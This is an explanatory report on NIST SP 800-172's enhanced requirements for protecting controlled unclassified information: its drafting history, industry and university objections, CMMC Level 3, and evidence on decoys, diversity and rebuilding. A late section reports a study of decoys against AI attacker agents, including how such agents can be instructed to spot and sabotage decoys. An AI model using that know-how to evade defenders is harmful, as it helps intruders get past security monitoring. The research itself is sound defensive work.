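NIST didn't say which attacks it meant, but there had been many. RAND (2020) describes foreign actors stealing large amounts of sensitive data from defense firms every day. It quotes the Secretary of the Navy, who said in 2018 that attempts to steal critical information were "increasing in both severity and sophistication". In June 2018, the Washington Post reported one of the worst cases. According to US officials, hackers working for the Chinese government broke into a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in January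 and February 2018. They took 614 gigabytes of data, including material on a project to arm submarines with a supersonic anti-ship missile. The contractor kept the data on an unclassified network, although officials said the collection as a whole could count as classified.

NIST responded with draft SP 800-171B, a supplement to the baseline. Ross and Pillitteri wrote it in the spring of 2019 with two co-authors from the Institute for Defense Analyses and two from MITRE, both non-profits that do research for the government. They assumed that an APT would sometimes get in whatever the contractor did, but, as Ross said when NIST released the draft, "The game is not lost after that initial penetration or breach." Much of the draft is therefore about what happens after a breach.

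### Thirty-three requirements and a cost estimate

The draft contained 33 requirements, running from 3.1.1e to 3.14.6e. The defense industry's information-sharing body reproduced them all in an attachment to its comments (ND-ISAC, 2019). MeriTalk also gave 33, but the law firm Hunton counted 31 in *NIST Issues Draft Cybersecurity Guidelines for Federal Contractors*, and NIST gave 32 in its press release. The number 35 also circulates, probably because the 2021 edition has 35 requirements.

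The draft's 33 enhanced requirements included a security operations center staffed around the clock, a team that hunts for hidden intruders, and measures to mislead them. Thirteen of the 33 concerned risk assessment or the integrity of systems and information. Four of the baseline's 14 families of requirements, including physical protection and logging, had no enhanced requirements.

In a cost analysis published with the draft, the Defense Department expected the requirements to affect less than 0.05% of the contractors that handle its CUI, according to Inside Government Contracts. The blog prints that percentage in square brackets, which normally mark an editor's change, so it may not be exactly what the department wrote. If the total was roughly the 60,000 contractors that NIST mentioned, fewer than 30 companies would be affected.

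The estimated costs ranged up to $66 million for all defense contractors together, according to *Response to NIST Request for Public Comment on SP 800-171B* (2019), which the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research universities, submitted with four other higher education bodies. Divided among 30 companies, $66 million would average $2.2 million each, but this is a rough figure that assumes the cost estimate and the number of companies describe the same group.

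The department identified the requirement that contractors isolate parts of their systems as the main source of cost. The department interpreted this as separating the computers used to develop a critical program from those used for other CUI or for commercial products. A company that had run everything on one network would have to build a second.

The department also said these costs would typically be allowable, meaning a contractor could charge them to the government. That helps a company whose contract reimburses its costs, but Inside Government Contracts points out that a company selling commercial items at a set price would have to raise that price to recover the money. A university that wanted to be ready before it bid would also have to spend the money first and hope to win the contract.

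### What the commenters objected to

FCW (2019), a magazine about federal technology, reports that NIST received more than 600 responses, with more than a dozen on every requirement in the draft. The 600 are probably individual comments rather than separate submissions, because NIST's *Comments Received on Draft SP 800-171B* has only 45 entries, and the ND-ISAC submission alone contains 116 numbered comments. Thirteen universities commented separately, as did Boeing, Raytheon, DARPA (the Defense Department's research agency) and MITRE, which had supplied two of the draft's authors.

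FCW reported that one of the most common questions about the draft was "does this apply to me or my systems?" The draft did not make this clear. ND-ISAC, which had about 100 member companies, complained that NIST had not defined "critical program" anywhere and had left both that term and "high value asset" out of the glossary. Companies needed to know which programs counted before they could work out which systems to rebuild.

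ND-ISAC also disliked the numbering and placement of the new requirements. NIST had put them in a separate document, with numbers ending in "e", such as 3.6.1e. ND-ISAC wanted them listed under each family in SP 800-171 itself, after the basic and derived requirements and numbered in sequence. This matters because contractors read these documents as contract terms, and two overlapping lists make it easier to miss a requirement. ND-ISAC also objected that some of the new requirements referred to SP 800-53 controls that NIST had not yet published, so contractors couldn't look up the source of the requirements they were commenting on.

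ND-ISAC's remaining objections were about whether the measures were feasible and worthwhile. It argued that requiring a staffed operations center would favor large companies that already had one. The requirement could also make a company less safe overall, because the company would move its few security analysts to the part of the network that the requirements covered and leave the rest with less attention. Decoys and false information would be expensive and legally risky, and in its members' experience the government usually asked for them by contract, for national security systems. ND-ISAC also thought that some requirements, including varied components and two-person approval, would do little against an APT.

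ND-ISAC's members would have had to pay for all this, so they had a reason to find the draft impractical. But the point about moving analysts doesn't depend on their interests, and the problem is familiar to people who have seen a small security team take on a new duty.

The universities were more worried about timing. They often negotiate away draft contract terms that don't fit the work, but COGR wrote that they could not handle these requirements that way, because no institution could adopt them within a normal contract negotiation. Many research universities are public, and under their procurement rules a large purchase can take a year or more. A university that learned of the requirements only when the contract arrived would have to refuse the work or promise something it couldn't yet deliver. The associations wanted agencies to say in their funding announcements whether the tier would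 apply, and to allow several years for adoption.

One university estimated that running a network of decoys, a threat-hunting team and related measures could easily cost $1 million to $3 million a year. At the high end, that is $15 million over five years, nearly a quarter of the department's $66 million ceiling for all its contractors. The two estimates may cover different periods and different work, and the university had an interest in a high number. Still, the associations were probably right that the department had in mind large defense companies, which already employ people who do some of this work.

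COGR also worried that agencies might use the tier too freely. It listed research areas of high value to US adversaries, including artificial intelligence, supercomputers, genetics and agriculture, and warned that each agency might interpret "critical program" in its own arbitrary way. It asked NIST to declare the requirements inappropriate for fundamental research, which a presidential directive protects from such restrictions. It suggested that the government could classify any information that needed this much protection.

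Classifying the information in high-value programs would have simplified the rules, but classified work generally requires cleared staff and approved facilities, and much of the defense supply chain has neither. The second tier gives agencies an option between the baseline and classification.

### What NIST changed

NIST had answered some of these worries in advance. Ross expected the requirements to affect few programs, and the draft allowed contractors to hire outside firms for tasks such as running an operations center. The department addressed the expense in its cost analysis. But a university still could not tell from NIST's answers or the cost analysis whether its next grant would include the second tier.

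NIST's main reply came in July 2020, when it issued a second draft under a new number, SP 800-172. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* (2020) lists four changes that NIST made after the comments. NIST updated the guidance on scope and applicability, made the selection of requirements more flexible so that organizations could customize their security, added blanks to some requirements for organizations to fill in, and explained how each requirement would affect an attacker.

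In the announcement for the 2019 draft, the enhanced requirements "are to be implemented" on top of the baseline. In the 2020 announcement, they "can be implemented" as a federal agency identifies and selects them. An agency could now choose some requirements and leave out the rest, which addressed much of the complaint about cost. The scope may also have widened, from CUI "contained in" a critical program or high value asset to CUI "associated with" one. For example, a supplier's test results might be associated with a missile program without being contained in it.

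The February 2021 edition kept this approach. For example, the 2019 draft had called for a full-time operations center, which many commenters called unrealistic. In the 2021 edition, NIST replaced that demand with a blank for the center's operating hours, leaving others to set them. When the Defense Department filled in the blank for CMMC Level 3, it chose 24 hours a day, seven days a week, with an allowance for remote and on-call staff.

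The department did drop some of the measures that industry disliked most. Its CMMC Model Overview lists the 24 requirements it chose for Level 3, and they don't include misleading the attacker, using varied components or making systems unpredictable, all of which ND-ISAC had asked NIST to delete. The department kept isolation, even though its own analysis had named it as the main cost. DefenseScoop reports that the proposed CMMC rule also estimated the cost of implementing and maintaining the selected requirements, because earlier rules had not imposed them.

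NIST never defined which programs or assets qualify for the second tier, although commenters had asked for that definition more often than any other. A law-firm alert published on JD Supra noted that the July 2020 draft gave no guidance on how to decide, and the 2021 edition also left the decision to agencies.

### How information comes under the second tier

Under the resulting rule, the second tier still applies only when an agency designates the program or asset and writes the requirements it wants into the agreement. Those requirements cover only the parts of the contractor's system that handle the designated information and the parts that protect them.

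A contractor can't tell from the information itself whether the second tier applies. For the baseline, it can look up the information's category in the CUI registry, and the answer should be the same whichever agency it works for. The second tier has no such registry, so two agencies could fund similar research at the same university and disagree about whether it needs enhanced protection.

The definition of a critical program, given earlier, comes from the Defense Department. For high value assets, the 2019 draft cited Memorandum M-19-03 from the White House budget office. That memorandum covers federal information and systems that are of high value to the government or its adversaries, that an agency needs for its essential functions, or that help keep the civilian government's networks secure. COGR objected that this was a process for the government's own systems, and that nobody had explained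 how it would work for a contractor's. It also noted that the referenced documents mention "adversary and criminal interest", which an agency could read as a reason to include almost anything worth stealing.

Both definitions require a judgment about importance, and neither sets a threshold. NIST understandably left that judgment to agencies, since it publishes recommendations and doesn't run weapons programs, so it is poorly placed to rank them. But it could have required agencies to publish their criteria or to announce a designation before bidding starts, as the universities wanted. Agencies would still have made the judgment, and contractors would have had time to prepare.

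### Should more companies have to meet it?

The main argument for a narrow tier is cost. The low end of the university's estimate for decoys and threat hunting is $1 million a year. If each of 60,000 contractors spent that much, the total would be $60 billion a year. A small machine shop would spend much less than a university, so the real total would be lower, but it would still be far more than the $66 million the department expected.

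The other constraint is a shortage of skilled people, which money can't quickly fix. Threat hunters have to recognize an intruder when no alarm has gone off. If thousands of companies had to hire them at once, many would get a service that met the requirement only on paper, and the programs that most needed good hunters would have to compete for them.

One argument against limiting the tier is that intruders can start at a company that isn't on the agency's list. A supplier that holds none of the designated information stays outside the tier, but it may exchange email with the main contractor every day or have an account on its ordering system. An intruder who controls that supplier can send a message that the main contractor's staff have good reason to trust. The enhanced requirements should make the next steps harder, but the intruder's first step is still much easier. Moving analysts,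 which ND-ISAC warned about, would make this worse, because an intruder would prefer to begin in the neglected parts of the network.

Designation can also come too late. An agency may call a program critical only once it has shown promise, when its early designs have already been on ordinary networks for years. NIST said that these intruders sometimes steal information years after the initial breach, so a company that adopts the tier in a program's third year could already have an intruder on its network. Officials thought the files stolen in the 2018 Navy theft were more sensitive together than separately. An agency that assesses information contract by contract may also not notice what has accumulated on one company's server.

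The cost argument is convincing for expensive measures, such as a staffed operations center and a separate network, but much weaker for cheap ones. For example, the 2019 draft required contractors to protect their systems when worrying information emerges about someone with access to CUI. A 40-person company can do this without a threat hunter, and ND-ISAC, which was not inclined to approve of the draft, rated the requirement's impact as low or moderate on every criterion it used.

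The 2019 draft placed ongoing checks on staff and a plan for supply chain risks in the enhanced tier, but Revision 3 of SP 800-171 later added versions of both to the baseline. Defense contractors are still on Revision 2, so for them these requirements remain in the enhanced tier, which most will never have to meet.

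## What does SP 800-172 add to the baseline?

SP 800-172 adds stronger protections for a system's most sensitive parts and ways for defenders to find and contain an intruder who gets past them. NIST has assumed since the 2019 draft that some intruders will get through. In the September 2025 draft of Revision 3, Ross and Pillitteri argue that defenders then need additional measures to detect, mislead and slow the intruders.

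The requirement wording and label counts below come from that draft, and NIST may have changed details before issuing the final Revision 3 in May 2026. The main content seems unchanged, since the draft matches the changes NIST highlighted in May, including more requirements on access control, network segmentation, asset management and the supply chain.

### Three strategies

Penetration-resistant architecture uses technology, engineering and procedures to limit an adversary's chances to enter a system and stay there. It is the closest to ordinary security of NIST's three strategies.

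Damage-limiting operations are procedures for detecting break-ins and limiting their effects. NIST includes undetected break-ins, so some of these measures have to run all the time. For example, one requirement is that companies store a system's logs on physically separate equipment, so that an intruder who takes over a server can't easily erase the evidence before anyone looks for it.

Cyber resiliency is the ability to keep working during an attack and recover afterward. Unlike the baseline, SP 800-172 sets a time limit for restoring a system to a known state after a compromise and requires companies to test their backups.

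NIST advises agencies to balance their choices across the three strategies, but only 12 of the 93 active requirements in the draft's first 14 families support cyber resiliency. Eight of those 12 involve deception, varied or shifting technology, or regular replacement of components. An agency that avoids those measures, as the Defense Department did for CMMC Level 3, has only four resiliency requirements left in those families. They cover keeping old configurations, testing backups, restoring systems, and withstanding attacks that flood a system with traffic.

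### Five effects on the adversary

NIST also labels each requirement with the effects it should have on an attacker. It takes these from SP 800-160 Volume 2, its guide to building cyber-resilient systems:

- Redirect: steer the attacker toward the wrong target or feed them false information.
- Preclude: prevent a step of the attack from happening or from having any effect.
- Impede: make a step slower or more laborious, or confine it to part of the system.
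- Limit: reduce how much damage an attack does or how long the damage lasts.
- Expose: detect the attacker, study their methods and share what the defenders learn.

Most labels also have a more specific term in parentheses. Threat hunting, for example, carries "Preclude (Expunge)", because hunters remove malicious code they find, and "Limit (Shorten, Reduce)", because finding an intruder early reduces the harm. The main measures have these labels in the draft:

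| Measure | What the agency or contractor must specify | Strategy | Intended effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual authorization | Which commands or actions need two people | Penetration-resistant architecture | Preclude, impede |
| Device attestation | The process that vouches for a device | Penetration-resistant architecture | Preclude, impede, expose |
| Protection of boot firmware | Which components, and by what mechanisms | Penetration-resistant architecture | Preclude, impede |
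| Isolation of components | Which components | Penetration-resistant architecture | Preclude, impede, limit |
| Security operations center | Nothing | Damage-limiting operations | Limit, expose |
| Threat hunting | How often | Damage-limiting operations | Preclude, limit, expose |
| Penetration testing | How often, and on which systems | Penetration-resistant architecture, damage-limiting operations | Preclude, impede, expose |

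An agency can use the labels to check its selection for gaps. If none of the requirements it has chosen is labeled "expose", for example, its contractor may never learn of a break-in. But the labels are coarse, since 78 of the 93 requirements in the first 14 families are labeled "preclude" and only two are labeled "redirect".

The labels describe what NIST expects a measure to do, and NIST gives no success rates for them. Ross and Pillitteri say they based new requirements partly on threat intelligence and "empirical data from cyber-attacks". But the entry for each requirement cites only the SP 800-53 controls it is based on, so readers can't check which attacks led to which requirement.

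### Making entry and movement harder

Under dual authorization, also called two-person control, the system won't carry out certain commands until two authorized people approve them. One administrator enters the command, and the system holds it until a colleague accepts or rejects it from a separate account. NIST intends this to defend against dishonest insiders and against outsiders who have obtained an insider's credentials.

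Requiring two people for every command would make maintenance very slow, so a company would normally require them only for a short list of actions, such as bulk copying of protected files. The draft has separate dual authorization requirements for moving or deleting logs, changing the system, wiping storage media and destroying backups. The requirement for system changes is especially important, because without it a single administrator could switch off dual authorization. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, but this won't help much if they receive so many requests, say 40 a day, that they stop reading them.

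Device attestation checks the computer as well as the person using it. It can use a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a larger piece of data. If the data changes, so does the hash. When a laptop connects, a server compares the hashes of its software and settings with values the company has approved. If they differ, the server refuses the connection, even if the user has entered the right password. Legitimate updates also change the hashes, so the company must record new values with each update or it will lock out its own staff. A related requirement makes devices prove their identity to each other cryptographically, which helps prevent a laptop from connecting to an impostor server.

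Attestation depends on the computer's report being accurate, and an intruder who controls the boot firmware, the software that runs before the operating system loads, may be able to falsify that report. Malicious code in the firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system and everything that runs on it, and corrupted firmware can make the machine permanently unusable. NIST regards unauthorized changes to boot firmware as a possible sign of a sophisticated, targeted attack. The draft requires mechanisms to protect the firmware but doesn't specify which ones. NIST's examples are checking that an update is genuine before installing it and stopping unauthorized programs from modifying the firmware.

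Isolation limits where an intruder can go from the first machine they control. A company can divide its network into subnetworks and send all traffic between them through a firewall or gateway that allows only certain connections. NIST gives the example of a commercial aircraft, where the command-and-control system should be on a different subnetwork from the in-flight entertainment. Another requirement puts security tools on physically separate subnetworks, so intruders can't study how the defenders work.

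Several isolation requirements let the agency or contractor choose between physical and logical separation. Physical separation uses different equipment, perhaps in different rooms. Logical separation uses software settings on shared equipment. It is cheaper, but it fails if an intruder gains control of those settings, which may require only an administrator's account.

These measures help little if the company bought equipment that someone had already tampered with. To address this, Revision 3 adds a family of supply chain requirements, drawing on SP 800-53, which distinguishes a component's provenance from its authenticity. Provenance covers where a component came from, who has owned it and what they changed. Authenticity means that the component is what its maker claims, not a counterfeit. A company has to check both, because someone can alter a genuine chip in transit and a counterfeit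 can arrive with convincing paperwork.

Other parts of the draft support these checks by requiring companies to control which components enter and leave the building, train staff to recognize counterfeits, and use cryptography to detect unauthorized changes to software and firmware. Digital signatures are good evidence that software hasn't changed since its maker signed it, but they can't reveal whether an intruder corrupted it before then, and they don't cover an extra part soldered onto a circuit board.

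### Looking for an intruder who is already inside

A security operations center is a team that watches a company's systems and responds to incidents. It combines data from firewalls, routers and individual computers, because events that look harmless on each machine may look suspicious together. The 2021 edition leaves a blank for the center's operating hours. The draft only requires a company to establish and maintain a center, so one that closes at 5 p.m. would qualify unless the contract specifies hours.

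Threat hunters search for indicators of compromise, such as unusual network traffic or unexpected changes to files, and then track and disrupt whatever they find. The agency or contractor decides how often they do this, and yearly hunts would still leave a patient intruder months to work.

Penetration testers attack the company's systems with its permission to find weaknesses before an adversary does. In the standard method NIST describes, they start with full knowledge of the system, identify likely vulnerabilities, and then test which ones they can exploit. The company may add a red team, which imitates a particular kind of adversary. NIST notes that a penetration test measures resistance only within set limits of time, resources and skill. Withstanding two weeks of testing by four people is useful evidence, but it doesn't show how the company would fare against a state that keeps trying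 for three years.

### Stolen credentials: an example

Suppose a contractor keeps the design of a missile sensor in one large file on an isolated server. Intruders working for a foreign intelligence service copy the company's login page and trick an administrator into using the fake. The fake page passes her password and one-time code to the real site within seconds, logging the intruders in as her.

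The baseline now does little more to stop the intruders because, as in the machine shop, they are using a valid account. Least privilege helps even less than it did there, since administrators need wide access. If the firewall blocks the upload, the intruders can use the administrator's privileges to change its rules.

Device attestation is the first enhanced requirement that obstructs the intruders. Their own computer doesn't match any configuration the company has approved, so the gateway refuses it. They have to get malicious code onto the administrator's laptop and work through that instead. If their code changes anything that attestation measures, the gateway will refuse the laptop too. But some attestation systems only measure a computer when it starts, so they could miss code that runs in memory afterward. Protecting the boot firmware should at least stop the intruders from hiding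 beneath the operating system.

NIST lets agencies extend the enhanced requirements to any component that provides "a direct attack path" to the protected components. An administrator's laptop is an obvious candidate, even if it is outside the protected part of the network, where a contractor could argue that the requirements don't apply.

Isolation prevents the laptop from reaching the file server directly. All traffic goes through a gateway. Under the draft's information flow requirements, the gateway can read a label attached to the file and block the file from leaving the enclave. An administrator may still be able to remove the label or rewrite the gateway's rules.

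Dual authorization blocks both of those changes if the company put them on its list. A second administrator receives the request to relabel the sensor design and, if he is careful, phones his colleague to ask why. The intruders then have to take over his account too or give him a believable reason for the change. If he is busy, a forged maintenance ticket might be enough.

Another enhanced requirement calls for monitoring accounts for atypical use, such as logins at strange hours or from unfamiliar places. By this point the intruders have left records of a refused device, a login at 3 a.m. and a rejected request, all from the same account. Analysts in the operations center could see this pattern, but only if someone is on duty to look. The logs are on separate equipment, so the intruders can't simply delete them.

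More patient intruders could avoid exporting the file by opening it during working hours and copying what appears on the administrator's screen, a few pages at a time. No rule blocks this and no alarm goes off. Threat hunters might catch it by checking which administrators opened design files on days when no maintenance was due, but they would probably miss it if the administrator opens that file every week.

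The measures also depend on each other. Without isolation, for example, the intruders might copy the file over an ordinary network connection that requires no second approval. The Defense Department's list of CMMC Level 3 requirements includes device checks, isolation, an operations center and threat hunting, but not dual authorization. A contractor could therefore hold that certification and still let one administrator's account remove the label from the file.

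### From the 2021 edition to Revision 3

The 2021 edition has 35 requirements. In an alert that Mondaq republished, the law firm Wiley Rein counts 80 additions, 12 withdrawals and 12 significant changes in Revision 3. That would leave 103 requirements in force, almost three times as many as before. ComplianceForge's *NIST SP 800-172 Compliance Resource Center*, a page from a company that sells compliance documents, gives a total of 115, which is the sum of 35 and 80 and so seems to include the withdrawn requirements.

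Some of this growth comes only from NIST dividing broad requirements into several narrow ones. For example, the 2021 edition has one requirement on dual authorization, and the draft has five. But the draft also has 11 requirements on logging, maintenance, storage media and physical protection, topics on which the 2021 edition has none.

Some additions are fairly ordinary measures. In the first 14 families, 13 requirements come from moderate-baseline controls that NIST left out of SP 800-171. One requires automatic alerts when a system shows signs of compromise. An agency's own moderate-level systems normally have such alerts, but a contractor holding the same information needs them only if an agency selects the requirement.

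The three new families (planning, acquisition and the supply chain) probably account for only about ten of the 80 additions, assuming the final text has as many entries in the other 14 families as the draft. Access control and network protection grew more. Wiley Rein, however, says that much of the new material concerns acquisition and the supply chain.

CMMC Level 3 still uses 24 requirements from the 2021 edition. FutureFeed's *NIST 800-172 and CMMC Level 3*, a help page from a compliance software company, warns that lists of these requirements often differ because some are based on drafts of the CMMC rule or on Revision 3. Seven of the 24 concern risk assessment, including threat hunting and plans for supply chain risks.

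In the draft, NIST has withdrawn nine of the 24 requirements on the department's list and moved their content to other requirements, in some cases in Revision 3 of SP 800-171. This leaves gaps if an agency applies the new SP 800-172 to a contractor still on Revision 2 of the baseline. For instance, the duty to protect systems when worrying information emerges about an employee is no longer in the enhanced tier and was never in Revision 2, so the contractor would have that duty only if the agency added it separately. The same is true of the requirement for a supply chain risk plan.

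According to the Wiley Rein alert, the Defense Department plans to update the CMMC requirements through further rulemaking. Other agencies can already write Revision 3 into their agreements.

### What "meets SP 800-172" means

In its abstract, the final SP 800-172 tells agencies to select requirements based on their missions and ongoing risk assessments. One agency might select 60 requirements for a satellite program, while another selects eight for a medical database. Contractors on both could truthfully say they meet the SP 800-172 requirements in their contracts.

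Even two contractors with the same list of requirements can end up with very different security, because of the organization-defined parameters. Suppose both must use dual authorization, but one applies it to every export of protected files and the other only to the deletion of user accounts. An attacker with an administrator's stolen credentials would need a second person's approval to export the files at the first company but not at the second. Similarly, one company could meet the penetration testing requirement by testing its public website every three years, and another by testing its whole enclave every six months.

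An outside assessment doesn't remove this ambiguity. *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) provides procedures for checking the requirements, but an assessor can confirm that a company tests every three years, as its contract requires, without judging whether three years is too long.

To interpret a claim of compliance with SP 800-172, a customer or regulator needs to know the edition, the selected requirements, the parameter values and the boundary of the system they cover. CMMC Level 3 comes closest to a fixed meaning because the Defense Department has published its selected requirements and parameter values, though the system boundary still differs between companies.

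## Do deception, diversity and non-persistence work against persistent intruders?

Controlled experiments show that decoys slow skilled attackers and help reveal them. NIST's case for diversity and non-persistence rests on reasoning about how intruders work, and simple arithmetic shows when that reasoning holds. The Defense Department left all three techniques out of CMMC Level 3.

Deception misleads intruders about what is on a network. Diversity means using varied products and routines, so an attack that works on one machine may fail on the next. Non-persistence means keeping machines and data for a limited time and then rebuilding or deleting them, which also removes anything an intruder has left there.

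### What NIST asks for

The 2025 draft by Ross and Pillitteri has 11 requirements on these techniques in its families on system protection and integrity, and another on supplier diversity in its planning family. These are the 11:

| Technique | Requirement | What the agency or contractor must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Decoys | Nothing |
| Deception | Concealment and misdirection | The methods |
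| Deception | Tainting | Which systems carry the marks |
| Diversity | Heterogeneity | Which components must vary |
| Diversity | Randomness | The methods |
| Diversity | Virtualization techniques | How often operating systems and applications change |
| Diversity | Changing the location of processing and storage | What moves, and how often |
| Diversity | Platform-independent applications | Which applications |
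| Non-persistence | Non-persistent components and services | Which ones, and when they end |
| Non-persistence | Refresh from trusted sources | Which sources |
| Non-persistence | Non-persistent information | Which information, and how often to refresh it |

NIST wants companies to isolate their decoys so that malicious code an intruder plants there can't spread to real systems. But the requirement doesn't specify how many decoys a company needs or how convincing they should be, so a contractor could comply with a single decoy server that it has forgotten about.

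Defenders can conceal a real system by disguising it with virtualization, which lets one physical computer imitate several. They can also make real machines look like decoys, which *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) calls two-sided deception. An intruder who avoids anything suspicious may then avoid the real machines too.

Tainting marks information so that its owner can learn of a theft. In NIST's simplest example, a company adds false email addresses to a database. If mail arrives at one of them, somebody has copied the database. Software hidden in the data can also contact the owner and may reveal where the data went. Tainting can't prevent a theft, and NIST labels it only as a way to expose one.

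### Decoys against professional attackers

The best evidence on decoys comes from *The Tularosa study*, which put over 130 professional red-teamers on a simulated network. Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues say it is the largest study of its kind on such professionals that they know of.

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) later reported the attack results for 123 participants. Each spent a full day alone on an identical copy of a network with 50 real machines. For 60 of them, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines would but resisted every attack. The researchers also warned some participants in each condition that the network might contain deception. They instructed all participants to act as an APT with an initial foothold, the situation SP 800-172 is meant for.

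The second result column counts attempts to use EternalBlue, an attack on Windows, against real machines. The researchers had deliberately left some machines vulnerable to it.

| Group | Participants | Successful attacks reported, average | EternalBlue alerts on real machines, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
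| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Participants who faced decoys reported far fewer successes and spent much of their day on worthless targets. When they typed a command that included a machine's address, the address belonged to a decoy 52% of the time. Thirteen participants without decoys copied valuable files, compared with six who faced decoys. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

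Several other results were also close to the threshold, and the researchers made many comparisons and left out pairwise ones that weren't significant, so some individual findings may be due to chance. But most of the measures point the same way, so decoys probably had some effect.

Warned participants touched their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants were looking for the deception, and one wrote that they had wasted a lot of time on it. But unwarned participants triggered significantly more decoy alerts, according to Ferguson-Walter's thesis, as quoted in *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025). A company that advertises its decoys may therefore hinder intruders more but get fewer alerts about them.

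Part of deception's effect is psychological. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that red-teamers who believed in the deception were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt and to become frustrated. *The Moonraker Study* (2020), a separate controlled trial, also found more confusion and surprise. Its deception ran on the target computers and prevented participants from completing an assigned theft task.

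These trials measure how much decoys delay an attacker over a short period. A day's delay matters little to an APT, which can spend weeks watching which machines the staff actually use before it touches anything. The Tularosa network also had no human defenders, so nobody acted on the alerts. In a real company, defenders could use an alert in the first half hour to end the intrusion, but only if they read it.

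Decoys should produce few false alarms, because employees have no reason to use them. *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (2023) cites an experiment by Han and colleagues in which web decoys detected 67% of 150 participants and missed about 50, with a low rate of false alarms. The paper also notes that researchers have no standard way to evaluate decoys, so results from different experiments are hard to compare.

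### Decoys against AI attackers

Frustration presumably matters less when the attacker is an AI agent. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested decoys on two such attackers. One was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. The other was ARTEX, an open-source attack program that runs on a language model. ARTEX came out in July 2026, and by late August criminals and spies were using it, in some cases gaining privileged access within hours.

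Their defense uses an AI model to read a web application's source code before any attack and plan fake pages and credentials for it. A router then monitors visitors. When one uses a fake credential, opens a fake page or sends an attack to a spot the plan predicted, the router diverts all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. If a later attack from that visitor works, it breaks into the copy.

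The defense cut the number of vulnerable applications that Opus 4.8 broke into from 26 of 40 to five. ARTEX went from 20 to zero, although only 31 of its 40 defended runs were valid. The researchers had developed the defense on those 40 applications, so 20 new ones provide a fairer test. On these, ARTEX went from 15 break-ins to zero, and on 12 of them its attack worked only against the copy. The router typically identified ARTEX within about half a minute.

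ARTEX also reported planted secrets as genuine on 30 of the 120 tasks with decoys. In five of those reports, it correctly identified another item as a decoy. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs, so false information may be less useful against some models.

It is unclear how much of this protection comes from deception. The researchers didn't compare their defense with a router that blocks a visitor after the same warning signs, which might have worked just as well. They also gave the attacker its own connection to the application, so the router could always match traffic to the right visitor. A real intruder could change addresses and start again as a new visitor. The trial also covered only attacks on web applications, and an intruder with an administrator's stolen password may never need to send anything that looks like an attack.

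Intruders who expect decoys are a bigger problem here than in the Tularosa study, where a vague warning sent human red-teamers on a distracting hunt. An attacker can paste specific advice into every AI agent's instructions with almost no effort. Roh and colleagues told both attackers to be skeptical of convenient shortcuts but didn't teach them how to recognize a trap. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) gave AI attackers a list of signs that reveal decoys and ways to sabotage them. Roh and colleagues cite this work as evidence that instructions can make AI agents good at spotting decoys.

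More realistic decoys would help, and language models can generate them. *SoK* (Bridges, 2025) reviewed systems that do this and found only incremental progress in real-world deployments.

Cost is less of an obstacle than when universities complained about the 2019 draft. Roh and colleagues spent about $2 and 7 to 16 minutes planning the decoys for each application. Those figures exclude the staff who respond to alerts and the computers that run the second copy of the application. The copy is also more software to secure. In seven runs, an attacker that had gained control of the copy could see container names that distinguished the copy from the real application.

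False alarms could be more disruptive in this design, because the router would leave a wrongly identified employee working in a fake application. That never happened to the simulated ordinary visitor in 117 runs, but the visitor only followed links, whereas employees also routinely log in, search and upload files.

### When variety protects a secret, and when it exposes one

NIST expects heterogeneity to limit the damage from a flaw in any one product, including one planted in the supply chain. Whether it protects a secret depends on how the varied products are arranged.

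Suppose there is a 10% chance that an intruder has a working attack against any given product, and a company protects a file with two firewalls, one behind the other. If both firewalls are the same product, an attack that beats the first also beats the second, so the intruder has a 10% chance of getting through. If they are different products with unrelated flaws, the intruder needs a working attack against each, and the chance falls to 1%.

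Now suppose the company keeps a full copy of the file on each of two servers. If the servers run the same software, the chance of theft is again 10%. If they run different software, the chance rises to 19%, because the intruder can pick whichever server they know how to break into. Variety among copies therefore makes theft easier, unlike variety along a single path, which makes it harder. Running different software does help the company keep operating, because one attack is less likely to disable both servers. NIST's requirement for platform-independent applications serves the same purpose, since a company can move such applications to another operating system when its usual one is under attack.

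The 1% figure also assumes that the two products fail independently, and they often don't. Two operating systems may use the same encryption library or run on the same flawed processor. Even programs that separate teams write from scratch tend to fail together, because programmers make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. If half of the attacks that work on the first firewall also work on the second, the intruder's chance of getting past both is 5%, which is half the risk of using identical firewalls but five times the 1% estimate.

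Maintaining diverse systems reduces the benefit further. Ross and Pillitteri warn that diversity adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorized configurations. A company with two kinds of firewall has to follow two sets of security updates and train its staff on both products. If the staff don't know one of them well, that firewall may be easy to get through.

Randomness applies the same idea to routines. NIST's examples include performing routine actions at different times of day, changing suppliers and rotating staff roles. An intruder who can't predict when an administrator will be working will find it harder to choose a quiet moment. But irregular routines also make it harder for the company to notice unusual activity. If backups always run at midnight, a large transfer at 3 a.m. is suspicious, but if they run at random times, it may look like another backup.

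Moving target defense, in which a company keeps changing where it stores or processes information, makes intruders search again after each move. It does much less against an intruder with an employee's account, since the system has to direct employees to the new location.

### How often to rebuild

NIST points out that periodic rebuilding has the advantage of not requiring the company to find an intruder first. NIST wants rebuilding to be frequent enough to stop an attack from spreading or having its intended effect, but not so frequent that the system becomes unstable.

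Suppose an intruder needs T hours on a machine to reach the target, and the company rebuilds the machine every R hours. If T is longer than R, the rebuild always interrupts the attack. If T is shorter, and the intruder arrives at a random point in the cycle, the chance of finishing before the rebuild is 1 − T/R.

| Hours the intruder needs (T) | Hours between rebuilds (R) | Chance of finishing in one visit |
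|---|---|---|
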